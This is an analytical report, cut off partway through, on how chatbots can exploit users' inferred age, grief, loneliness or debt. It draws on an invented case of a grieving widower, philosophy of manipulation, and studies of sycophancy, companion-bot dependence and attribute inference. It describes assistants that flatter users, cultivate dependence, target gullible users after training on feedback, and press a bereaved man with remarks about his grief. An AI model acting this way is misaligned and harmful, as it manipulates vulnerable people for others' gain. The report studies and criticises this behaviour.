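# Exploiting vulnerabilities inferred from a user's age, distress or circumstances

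## What is a vulnerability, and how can software exploit one?

People tell chatbots a good deal about themselves, some of it unintentionally. Spelling may suggest a child, a long run of messages at four in the morning may suggest loneliness, and a question about payday loans may suggest debt. A chatbot can tailor its answers to such signs. Tailoring means adapting content or manner to what one knows or infers about a person, and much of it is harmless or kind. Exploitation means using a person's vulnerability to move them towards an outcome that serves someone else or harms them. Salesmen and fraudsters did this long before computers. Consumer law in Europe has rules against it, and the European Union's AI Act adds a ban aimed at AI systems. But the number of conversations in which it could happen has grown. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than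 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life.

An invented case shows how close the two can be. A 78-year-old man who has not given his age is using the chat assistant on a shopping site. He asks whether he should buy the site's membership plan for 40 dollars a month, and mentions that his wife died last month. A few minutes later he repeats the question in nearly the same words.

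One assistant lists the plan's benefits and tells him where to click, then lists the benefits again when he asks again. It would have answered a cheerful 30-year-old man the same way.

Another assistant tells him it is sorry about his wife. It says the plan is 480 dollars a year and saves money only for people who order often, then asks what he expects to order. When he repeats his question, it gives a shorter answer without mentioning that he has already asked, and asks him to say in his own words what he would be paying. It adds that it's fine to wait until next week to decide.

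The last assistant also offers condolences, then tells him that the evenings must be very quiet now, that members can chat with it at any hour, and that his wife would have wanted somebody to look after him. It treats the repeated question as hesitation and tells him he has practically decided.

The assistant that slows down and the assistant that presses him both act on the same two signs, so noticing his grief cannot be what makes the pressing wrong. Ignoring the signs is not obviously safe either, since a man who forgets that he has asked may also forget that he has subscribed. He may equally have asked twice because the first answer didn't help him. The pressing may also count as manipulation, meaning influence that gets around a person's judgement instead of informing it, but philosophers dispute that definition.

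### Kinds of vulnerability

In this report, a vulnerability is a condition or circumstance that makes a person less able than usual to judge or resist a particular influence, or more likely to be harmed by it. The term has a longer history in bioethics. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports that it is commonly defined there as a higher risk of harm, a reduced ability to protect oneself, or both.

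The definition includes "than usual" because everyone can be hurt. Some philosophers reasonably treat vulnerability as the universal condition of creatures who have bodies and depend on one another, but *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects that this sense of the word hides the needs of particular people at risk. Rogers and colleagues want to keep both senses, and use "more than ordinarily vulnerable" for the narrower one.

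The phrase "a particular influence" is needed because vulnerability is relational. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whose 1985 book Rogers and colleagues discuss at length, argued that a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats. The widower may be a shrewd judge of a used car and still be easily swayed by a mention of his wife. Vulnerability can also change quickly, as Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability*. Someone who is not vulnerable in January may be by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. They also describe a user much like the widower, a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is grieving a spouse. If a company has separate rules for old, ill and isolated users, it is hard to see which should apply to such a person.

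Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds sort vulnerabilities by their source.

**Inherent** vulnerability comes from being human, which means having a body, needs and feelings, and depending on others. It varies with age, health and disability. If the widower's memory is failing, that is an inherent vulnerability.

**Situational** vulnerability comes from circumstances and may be temporary. Rogers and colleagues use the example of a family living in emergency accommodation after a flood. The family is vulnerable for some weeks in a rich country with insurance and government help, but perhaps permanently in a poor country without either. Bereavement is another such circumstance.

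**Pathogenic** vulnerability comes from a bad relationship or institution, or from a remedy that backfires. For example, needing carers exposes people with cognitive disabilities to abuse by those carers.

These categories overlap. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, treat the pathogenic kind as a subset of the situational. They also concede that inherent and situational sources are not categorically distinct, because health depends on income and resilience depends on upbringing. The widower's slightly unreliable memory, for example, may have done him no harm while his wife kept the accounts.

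They also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is actual. All fertile women, for example, are dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on her health, her income and her distance from a hospital. Similarly, most old people who live alone are only dispositionally vulnerable to a sales pitch about loneliness. Treating them all as if the danger were present would be inaccurate and insulting.

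The pathogenic kind matters most here because a product can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a system designed to comfort that in practice deepens dependency. Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, are a natural place to look for this. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of such chatbots, describes participants who confided their problems, received support, and afterwards expressed dependence on the chatbot. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers, describes a software update that altered a companion's personality, a loss that felt like a partner disappearing. A routine update could hurt people in this way only after they had started using the product.

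Accounts like these cannot show whether the product caused the dependence or lonely people brought it with them, but an experiment can test the product's effect more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship by adjusting the model's internal activity, and followed users for a month. Relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, most of all at moderate settings. Distress at separation from the AI rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions, and rose faster the more the AI sought a relationship. That difference in rate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045 after correction), so the attachment results are safer to rely on.

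According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Xu and colleagues call dependence the ordinary structure of caring about someone's responses, and object only when a system amplifies it.

Dependence of this sort can arise in different ways. A companion app that people use to relieve loneliness, but that leaves them lonelier, is a remedy that backfires. A shop that cultivates the widower's attachment to sell him things was never meant as a remedy, and looks more like the abusive carer.

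### How pleasing the user becomes the goal

A shopping assistant might mention a dead wife because somebody instructed it to, but it can also do so without any such instruction. Understanding how this happens requires a rough idea of how developers make these systems.

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to write new text in reply to what it receives. It is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the model text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the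 scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The shopping assistant is a larger system that combines a model with a chat window, a catalogue and the seller's instructions.

Much depends on whether the score comes from a trained assessor, a factual check or the user's own rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observe that user feedback costs a company nothing to collect, helps it personalise the product, and suits its commercial interest in satisfaction and engagement (roughly, how much and how often people use the product).

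OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Among several changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and the company launched it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed on their own.

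In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants put more trust in the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model, although the same research found that such models can worsen users' judgement. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards users' well-being, explains how training can cause sycophancy. When the people who label answers reward affirmation, a model learns to confuse sympathy for a person with endorsement of their beliefs. A score based only on how pleased users are is not enough to distinguish comfort from flattery, because both can please them.

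Now suppose the shop trains its assistant using memberships sold as the score. If talking about quiet evenings sells more memberships to bereaved customers, training will make the assistant do it more often with those customers. This can happen even if no one at the shop thought of it or knows about it.

### Stated, inferred and merely learned

There are several ways the widower's assistant could come to treat him differently, and critics and defenders of chatbots often misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind.

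He stated that his wife had died. Anyone who reads the conversation can see it, and he presumably expected some acknowledgement.

He did not say that he is old, lonely or forgetful. If the system concludes that he is, based on his phrasing and the repeated question, that is an inferred vulnerability, meaning one derived from indirect signs rather than stated by the person. The inference may leave a trace, such as a note in a customer profile or a line in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It may also be wrong, and testing is needed to find out how often chatbots get such things right.

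Finally, the model may have formed no conclusion about him. Training may just have disposed it to produce certain sentences in response to certain cues. Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were described in background text that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The models learned to use contextual cues to behave harmfully towards those users and properly towards the rest. Because language models generated the users, the experiment shows that training can produce this pattern, but not how often it does so among real people.

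The line between inferring and responding is not sharp, because a network may carry something like a representation of grief in its internal activity without putting it into words. In practice, an investigator can find a stated fact in the transcript and may find an explicit inference in a log, but a learned response may show up only when someone compares the replies that many different customers received to the same question.

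Software can exploit someone without scheming, which it is doubtful that a shopping assistant does. Goodin's account of exploitation, as Rogers and colleagues summarise it, is taking unfair advantage of another person, and he thought the opportunity greatest where the stronger party controls something that the weaker one needs and cannot get elsewhere. A shop can take unfair advantage through its assistant, as it could through a salesman. But the definition at the start of this discussion requires only that the vulnerability be put to use, and a trained disposition can do that if the assistant's reply varies with the customer's grief and sells because of it. A plain answer that ends in a sale also serves the shop, but the grief is not what produces the sale.

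### From sign to harm

Between the widower's first message and any damage to him lie several steps, each of which can fail.

1. *Sign.* He mentions his wife's death and repeats a question.
2. *Inference.* The system concludes that he is old, grieving and perhaps forgetful.
3. *Changed behaviour.* It answers him otherwise than it would answer another customer with the same question.
4. *Changed decision.* He subscribes, though after a plain answer he would not have.
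5. *Harm.* He pays 480 dollars a year for a plan he does not use, or comes to rely on the assistant for company, or both.

He may have repeated himself because the page failed to load. The system may infer correctly and do nothing with the inference, or it may press him and he may laugh at it. So evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A demonstration that a model can guess a user's age does not establish what it does with the guess, and a transcript full of pressure does not establish that anybody gave in. The fourth step is the hardest to document because it requires knowing what the man would have done otherwise, which takes a comparison group and not just a single conversation.

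A system can learn to respond to signs of vulnerability without making any inference that an investigator could identify, so a safeguard that checks only for explicit inferences would miss this behaviour. Exploitation can also be complete before any harm occurs. If an assistant uses a man's grief to pressure him into buying a plan, it has exploited him even if he turns out to enjoy the plan.

The steps can also repeat, because exploiting one vulnerability can create another. If the widower comes to depend on the assistant for company, that dependence is a vulnerability he did not have when he first asked about the plan, and the software will exploit it in its next offer.

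## When does using a person's vulnerability count as manipulation?

The assistant told the widower that his evenings must be very quiet, but it did not lie outright about the membership plan, and it left him free to refuse. If it wronged him, it did so without fraud or force, and the usual word for such a wrong is manipulation. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and some of their disagreements affect which chatbots count as manipulative.

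### Hidden influence

In their especially influential account, *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by pointing out that summer shoppers stay out later and bring more commission, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Coercion takes away their choice, but they understand what she is doing and why they are giving in. On this account, a manipulator interferes with how people make decisions and can do so only if they don't notice, because people who know that somebody is trying to steer them can weigh that fact like any other and still decide for themselves.

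They illustrate this with two examples about a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, his friends parade martinis in front of him until he has one. This is not manipulation, because he can see what they are doing. In the second, his friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. This is manipulation, even though he agrees that he is better off sober.

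Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. They think only the hiddenness is strictly necessary, though. Exploiting a vulnerability is how the manipulator makes the hidden influence work, and targeting makes it more effective.

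"Hidden" is used broadly here and includes influence that violates assumptions people can normally rely on. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet is not hidden influence, even if a smoker does not know the psychology behind it, because he can guess roughly why it is there. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden.

Susser and colleagues apply the account to a leaked Facebook strategy document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Susser and colleagues consider such a practice undoubtedly manipulative, but Facebook denied engaging in it. They are less critical of Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road for a few more dollars, because these play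 on people's attachment to goals openly and with little targeting. Susser and colleagues would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills.

By this standard, the pressing assistant probably manipulates the widower, because he can read every word it writes without knowing that another customer would have got a list of benefits, or that the remark about quiet evenings is there because it helps make the sale.

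### Can manipulation happen in the open?

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows several counterexamples. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he can beat her to a promotion. Klenk adds a digital case in which a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plans not to have children.

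Susser and colleagues would say of the father and the employee that a target who cannot resist is coerced, and one who can resist but doesn't is persuaded by bad reasons. These two options don't seem to cover every case. They define persuasion as giving people reasons that they can reflect on and evaluate, and a craving for drink is hardly such a reason. But a craving doesn't compel someone as a gun to the head does, either. Many vulnerabilities consist in being only partly able to resist.

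Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride isn't manipulating him if the buyer sees through it. But whether the salesman is manipulating ought to depend on the salesman. The hidden-influence view also seems to put some of the blame on victims who could have noticed, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

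This second objection is less damaging than it looks. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to succeed to count as manipulation, so they mostly discuss manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can meet that definition even if one customer sees through it.

Cases of open influence are harder to answer, and they matter in practice. Suppose the shop puts a notice above the chat window explaining that the assistant adjusts its sales approach to the customer's mood and circumstances. If the widower reads and understands the notice, little remains hidden, so the hidden-influence account implies that the manipulation more or less stops. Klenk's argument is stronger here, because it is hard to believe that a notice makes so much difference to a man whose wife died last month.

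Klenk proposes that someone manipulates another person when he tries to get them to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals to them any reasons there may be for it. He first called this disregard carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he switched to "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators are far from lazy.

An assistant rewarded in training for selling memberships fits this description well, because the training reinforces whatever sells, whether or not it is informative. But so do many other cases, including parents who get a small child to do something by whatever works. Klenk can accept that these parents are manipulators because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. His definition also does not include vulnerability, so the sales-trained assistant would be manipulating a cheerful 30-year-old as much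 as the widower. The account leaves open what is special about the widower.

### The rival accounts

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys accounts of manipulation, most of which fall roughly into three groups.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the perfect example if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly everyone, including the assistant that presses the widower, because he does think about the plan. If the definition is broadened to cover any non-rational influence, a man who dresses up for a job interview counts as a manipulator.

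Others treat manipulation as trickery, which includes planting a false belief, inducing misplaced guilt and drawing excessive attention to something irrelevant. Noggle defended a version of this view in 1996. It fits the widower's case fairly well, because the assistant keeps his attention on his grief, which is entirely appropriate but has little to do with whether he orders often enough to justify 480 dollars a year. Trickery accounts do worse with nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without fooling anyone.

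Those cases best support the philosophers who treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Telling the widower that he has practically decided similarly makes it awkward for him to say no.

Joel Rudinow concluded in 1978 that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness, and that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at such a weakness. Of all the definitions in the survey, this one comes closest to making vulnerability central. Noggle objects that definitions of this kind join two things with "or" without explaining what they have in common. He later argued that tricks and pressure both induce mistakes. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and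 sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and lists exploiting psychological vulnerabilities as one of several features that make an influence more or less manipulative.

Anne Barnhill argues that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

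### Four conditions

In the widower's case, that feature is the use of his vulnerability. The accounts above suggest four conditions for this kind of manipulation, although none of these philosophers proposes exactly this list.

1. *Weakened judgement.* The vulnerability makes the person less able to judge or resist this particular influence.
2. *Tailoring.* The system's behaviour depends on the vulnerability, whether the system has inferred it or has only learned to respond to its signs.
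3. *Means.* The influence works through the weakness and not through reasons that the person can weigh.
4. *End.* The result serves somebody else's end, or is one that the person would not endorse on reflection.

The assistant that lists the plan's benefits twice doesn't tailor its reply. It may still sell a forgetful man something he has no use for, which could be negligent, but it isn't using his forgetfulness. The careful assistant does tailor its reply to his grief and repetition, but it tells him the yearly price, asks what he expects to order and says he can wait a week. He can weigh all of that, and it could just as easily lead him to decline as to buy. The pressing assistant meets all four conditions.

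The requirement of weakened judgement excludes cases where a person is vulnerable but the vulnerability doesn't affect the decision, as when a grieving man buys a printer cable. The condition about ends would be nearly useless by itself, because every sale serves the seller's ends.

The hardest part is deciding whether an influence works through a weakness or through reasons, because feelings and reasons can overlap. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. Similarly, a lonely man has a good reason to want company.

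These are ethical conditions. The EU AI Act has a legal definition of its own.

### Why intent, secrecy and harm are not on the list

The case of the recovering alcoholic shows that manipulation does not require secrecy. Her rival makes no secret of what he is doing, yet all four conditions hold. Her craving weakens her judgement, he picks his tactic because of it, he appeals to the craving instead of giving her reasons, and he wants the promotion for himself.

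Whether manipulation requires intent is more contentious. Susser and colleagues think it does, because people expect accidents and natural causes to affect them without their noticing, but do not expect somebody to be meddling with their decisions. The sales-trained assistant is the counterexample, since nobody at the shop may have thought of its remarks about quiet evenings. Noggle discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out variations of a website and keeps the ones that increase purchases. Some philosophers would say that such a system manipulates without intent, and others that it only does something resembling manipulation. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care.

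The question of whether manipulation requires conscious intent also arises with people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. The example will not convince everybody, because someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan is manipulative.

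*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a reasonable middle position by treating *non-accidental* influence as the relevant class. Training kept the remark about quiet evenings because it sold memberships, so its effect on the widower is not accidental. Intent still matters, because a shop that ordered the tactic deserves more blame than one that failed to check for it.

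Manipulation doesn't require harm either. The assistant has used the widower's grief even if he ends up enjoying the plan. According to Noggle, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, though harm plausibly makes it worse.

A purely benevolent case is harder to classify. If the widower mentions chest pains, the assistant might get him to see a doctor by saying that his wife would have begged him to go. This uses his grief, but the shop gains nothing and he would endorse the result, so by the four conditions it is not exploitation. Massimo Renzo would probably object that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal is still imposing his own end, that of getting you to reach it. But if "somebody else's end" is read that broadly, the condition excludes almost nothing. It seems better to accept that benevolent manipulation exists, and may sometimes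 be wrong, without calling it exploitation.

### When the person agrees and gains

Exploitation can also occur without manipulation. For example, a hotel might triple its prices for a family whose house has flooded. The family knows the price and has a good reason to pay it. Nobody has interfered with their judgement, but the hotel is still exploiting their situation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation. The hotel's exploitation is mutually beneficial, since an expensive room is better than no room. The entry also distinguishes exploitation within a transaction from structural exploitation, where the rules of a system unfairly favour one group over another. If competition pushed every shop into training its assistant on sales alone, bereaved customers might have a complaint against the system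 as well as against a particular shop.

Mutually beneficial exploitation raises the nonworseness problem, which philosophers trace to Alan Wertheimer's 1996 work. Suppose the hotel would do nothing wrong by renting out no rooms. If it instead offers the family an expensive room, they consent and end up better off, so it is hard to see how the offer could be morally worse than doing nothing. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that the consent is morally valid in many standard examples of exploitation. If valid consent makes a transaction permissible, many of those examples are not wrong.

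The shop could try the same defence. It had no duty to sell the widower anything, he agreed to the plan, and he likes it. But the defence relies on his consent, and people commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The assistant did its best to stop him from judging the plan soundly, whereas the flooded family judges the room soundly. The shop's freedom not to sell also doesn't entitle it to sell by any method. A dealer who is entitled to keep a car still may not lie to sell it, even if the buyer ends up pleased.

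The puzzle does show that the wrong need not lie in the bargain itself. The plan costs everyone 40 dollars a month, so a regulator who looked only at prices would find no problem.

Robert Goodin's 1985 book suggests that avoiding exploitation may not be enough. He argues that people have a special responsibility to protect those whose interests are particularly vulnerable to their choices. The assistant that lists the benefits twice exploits nobody, but it might still fall short of this duty. If the man may forget that he has subscribed, he is vulnerable to the shop in particular, because the shop will be taking the money. How much the shop owes him is debatable, since he may have children who look at his bank statements, and a shop doesn't have a social worker's responsibility for his welfare.

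### Does everyone count as vulnerable?

One might object that everybody has weaknesses, so the criterion covers all of commerce. The legal theorist Martha Fineman, among others, treats vulnerability as universal, and psychologists have documented biases that affect almost everyone. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith came close to condemning all advertising. He compared its target to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts, then kitchenware, then chamber pots. Michael Phillips, however, reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power.

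Whether using a person's vulnerability counts as manipulation depends mostly on whether the influence is tailored to that person. A billboard shows the same picture to everyone who passes. Susser and colleagues observe that older advertising mostly targeted vulnerabilities that almost everyone shares, whereas online systems can target those of one person.

This reply has a drawback. A shop that gave every customer the speech about quiet evenings would not be tailoring it, although the speech would presumably work best on the bereaved. Susser and colleagues would still call the speech manipulative if its influence were hidden, and that seems right. But the complaint would then be about a sales script, and the remedy would be to change the script, regardless of what the system could tell about its customers.

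Another objection is that calling people vulnerable is patronising. Sarah Skwire accused George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who wrote a book about how marketing manipulates people, of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". In her view, they saw choices they would not have made themselves and inferred that someone must have manipulated the people who made them. Noggle takes no side on whether this is fair to the book, but he agrees that it would be unjust to dismiss people's choices as the result of manipulation when one does not understand their needs.

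The four conditions avoid most of this objection because they concern how the influence worked, not whether the purchase was wise. If the widower hears the yearly price and buys the plan anyway because he likes chatting to the assistant, he has made no mistake that needs correcting. The criterion requires only that his grief weakens his judgement of this appeal, not that he is incompetent in general. The objection still has some force against the clause about what he would endorse on reflection, because somebody has to estimate that, and a stranger's estimate may be little more than the stranger's own preference. The widower's own later view is better evidence, if it is available.

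### Three tests on the widower

Nobody can observe the four conditions directly, so an investigator needs rougher tests.

**The removal test** checks whether the reply would change if the sign of vulnerability were absent. The investigator deletes only the sentence about the wife's death and compares the replies. Researchers do something similar when they give a model paired users who differ in one respect. A difference is good evidence of tailoring, but not of manipulation. The careful assistant's reply also changes, because it no longer includes condolences, so a rule against any change would forbid them. The test also misses the shop that gives everyone the same speech, because its reply stays the same. And it is not always clear what to remove. If the investigator deletes only the wife's death, the repeated question may still suggest old age, but deleting both signs leaves a rather different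 conversation.

**The disclosure test** is whether those who run the system would be willing to tell the widower why it replied as it did. It resembles a norm from the philosopher Moti Gorin, quoted by Klenk, that people should not hide their intentions from someone whose interests those intentions affect. The shop would presumably not want to explain that it mentions dead wives because this sells memberships. But to spare the widower's feelings, the careful assistant also didn't tell him that it had shortened its second answer because he might have forgotten the first. Tact often depends on not explaining oneself. A shameless shop, meanwhile, might disclose everything, like the employee who made no secret of wanting his colleague to drink. Where the model has merely learned a response, there may be no reasoning to disclose, only the fact that the response raised its score.

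**The benefit test** depends on whose interest the change in the reply serves. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, thinks that online influence should cause concern when the influencer's interests diverge from the target's. Pressing the widower serves the shop, whereas he would benefit from being slowed down. But the two sides' interests often overlap. A shop that treats bereaved customers kindly may keep them for years, and the profit doesn't make its kindness less real. The martini drinker's friends would easily pass the test, even though they influenced him secretly. The result can also depend on when one applies the test, since the widower may enjoy the company in the first month but resent the bill by the twelfth.

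The tests work better together than alone, because both assistants change their replies to the widower, the careful one for his benefit and the pressing one for the shop's. None of the tests shows whether his grief weakened his judgement of the offer.

They also leave a harder case unsettled. Suppose an assistant says that it is sorry about his wife, states the yearly price, and adds once that members can chat with it at any hour and that some people living alone like this. The reply changes with the sign of his grief, the shop could explain why without embarrassment, and both sides may gain. The transcript would be the same whether the last remark sold the plan by giving him a reason, because he considered whether he wanted the company, or by working on his grief, because he could not bear to think about the evening ahead.

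## How well can a chatbot infer age, distress or cognitive decline?

The widower never told the assistant that he is 78 or lonely, or that his memory may be failing. Whether a chatbot could infer these things matters because it could use them to treat him more gently or to take advantage of him. Accuracy varies widely by trait, and the best-known figures come from tests that were easier than his case would be.

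### What a conversation gives away

Users often state personal information outright, so a chatbot doesn't need to infer it. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and had a language model label all 1.24 million messages. The model flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. The median user had revealed personal information within the first 14% of their history. Work, education and daily habits came up most often. About 12% of the flagged messages were about mood or state of mind and 6% were about money, but only 1.5% were about the user's age.

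A model can often guess what people leave unsaid from their vocabulary and topics. In learning to predict text, it learns without explicit programming that people who mention locker combinations tend to be at school. The time of a message also helps. A model doesn't automatically know the time, but the company's servers record when each message arrives, and the developer can pass this to the model or to a separate program. Repetition within one chat is ambiguous, as the widower's case showed. Memory across sessions can strengthen weak signs, since a third question about payday loans in a month is stronger evidence of financial trouble than the first.

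*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a research prompt that tells a model to read a conversation and list lasting attributes of the user, with a reason and a confidence score for each. A stated fact gets 0.9 or more, a clear implication or repeated hint 0.6 to 0.89, and a weak implication 0.3 to 0.59. The widower's bereavement would fall in the top range, and his age might get 0.4. The prompt also tells the model to be exhaustive, so it would probably list his age despite the low score. The score is only the model's rating of its own guess. To learn whether guesses rated 0.4 are right 40% of the time, someone would have to check many of them against the facts.

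### From Reddit profiles to chat histories

Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. Across 520 profiles, GPT-4 got 84.6% of the attributes right with its first guess and about 95% with three guesses, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took less than a two-hundredth of the time. Anonymising the text did not reliably prevent the inferences. They also explored chatbots that draw out personal details with harmless-looking questions, which a model that only reads old posts can't do.

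People can make the same inferences, as the survey points out, so models mostly make them faster and cheaper. That is a large change, because shops did not employ people to read every customer's messages and guess the state of their marriage. The 85% figure is an average over attributes, and the correct answers came from people who had labelled the profiles by hand, so the test probably left out traits that human readers couldn't find in the comments.

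A model's guess about a user can also shape its answers without appearing in them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used small classifiers to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity, and displayed the estimates beside the chat. Users could also change these values. If someone set gender to male, the chatbot regenerated its answer to fit. This is better evidence than a correlation alone that the network was using something like a picture of its user, though it does not show that the picture was accurate.

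Zaman and Garimella ran a harder and more recent test on real chats. They discarded messages that stated the user's age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then had Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, guess details about the user from the rest. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall as missed cases or false alarms increase. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

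Of the traits Zaman and Garimella tested, income is the closest to debt. For 212 Indian participants, the model scored 0.56 on income brackets from ChatGPT histories, lower than the 0.62 it scored from Google searches. They acknowledge that leading commercial models might infer more than the one they used.

### Age

The four age brackets in that test started at 18, 25, 35 and 45. The model put about half of the users in the right bracket, whereas always guessing 25 to 34 would have been right for 40% of them. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its written explanations suggest that it took contemporary interests as a sign of youth, so it placed a person over 45 who asked about 3D modelling software in a younger bracket. Such a model might well guess that a 78-year-old who shops online and chats to an assistant is about thirty. When the model settled on the correct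 bracket, it typically needed 70% of the user's history first.

Companies can use more than text to infer a user's age. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT to find users under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists as signals how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions general topics of conversation. When the system is unsure, OpenAI applies the more protective settings. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now automatically moves accounts that it estimates belong to minors into a teen version, and can do so even if the user gave an adult date of birth. Adults moved by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

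The system's error rates are not public. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, complained in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had published neither false-positive nor false-negative rates. The closest available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so that rate would mean about 12 million of them were misclassified. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode but does not estimate how often this happens.

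Independent testers have tried to get the system to identify them as children. Between July and September 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, used accounts registered to adults and wrote as children would. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes roughly 1,000 prompts in a week about topics such as starting puberty and middle-school homework. No account moved to teen mode. The testers then stated several times that they were 13. The chatbot replied that people differ a lot at that age, and the accounts stayed in adult mode.

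The model that wrote the reply had evidently registered the age, but the separate system that classifies accounts had not acted on it. The test was somewhat unfair to the classifier, because the testers were presumably adults who kept adult hours and used accounts without years of history. A real 13-year-old might have produced more of the signals it looks for. Even so, a user who has just typed that she is 13 shouldn't need a usage history before the system acts on her age.

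### Distress and loneliness

Researchers can check a predicted age against a birth certificate, but depression has no equivalent record, so they usually test depression detectors against questionnaires. On one of these, the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 is the threshold for moderate depression. A high score indicates recent symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

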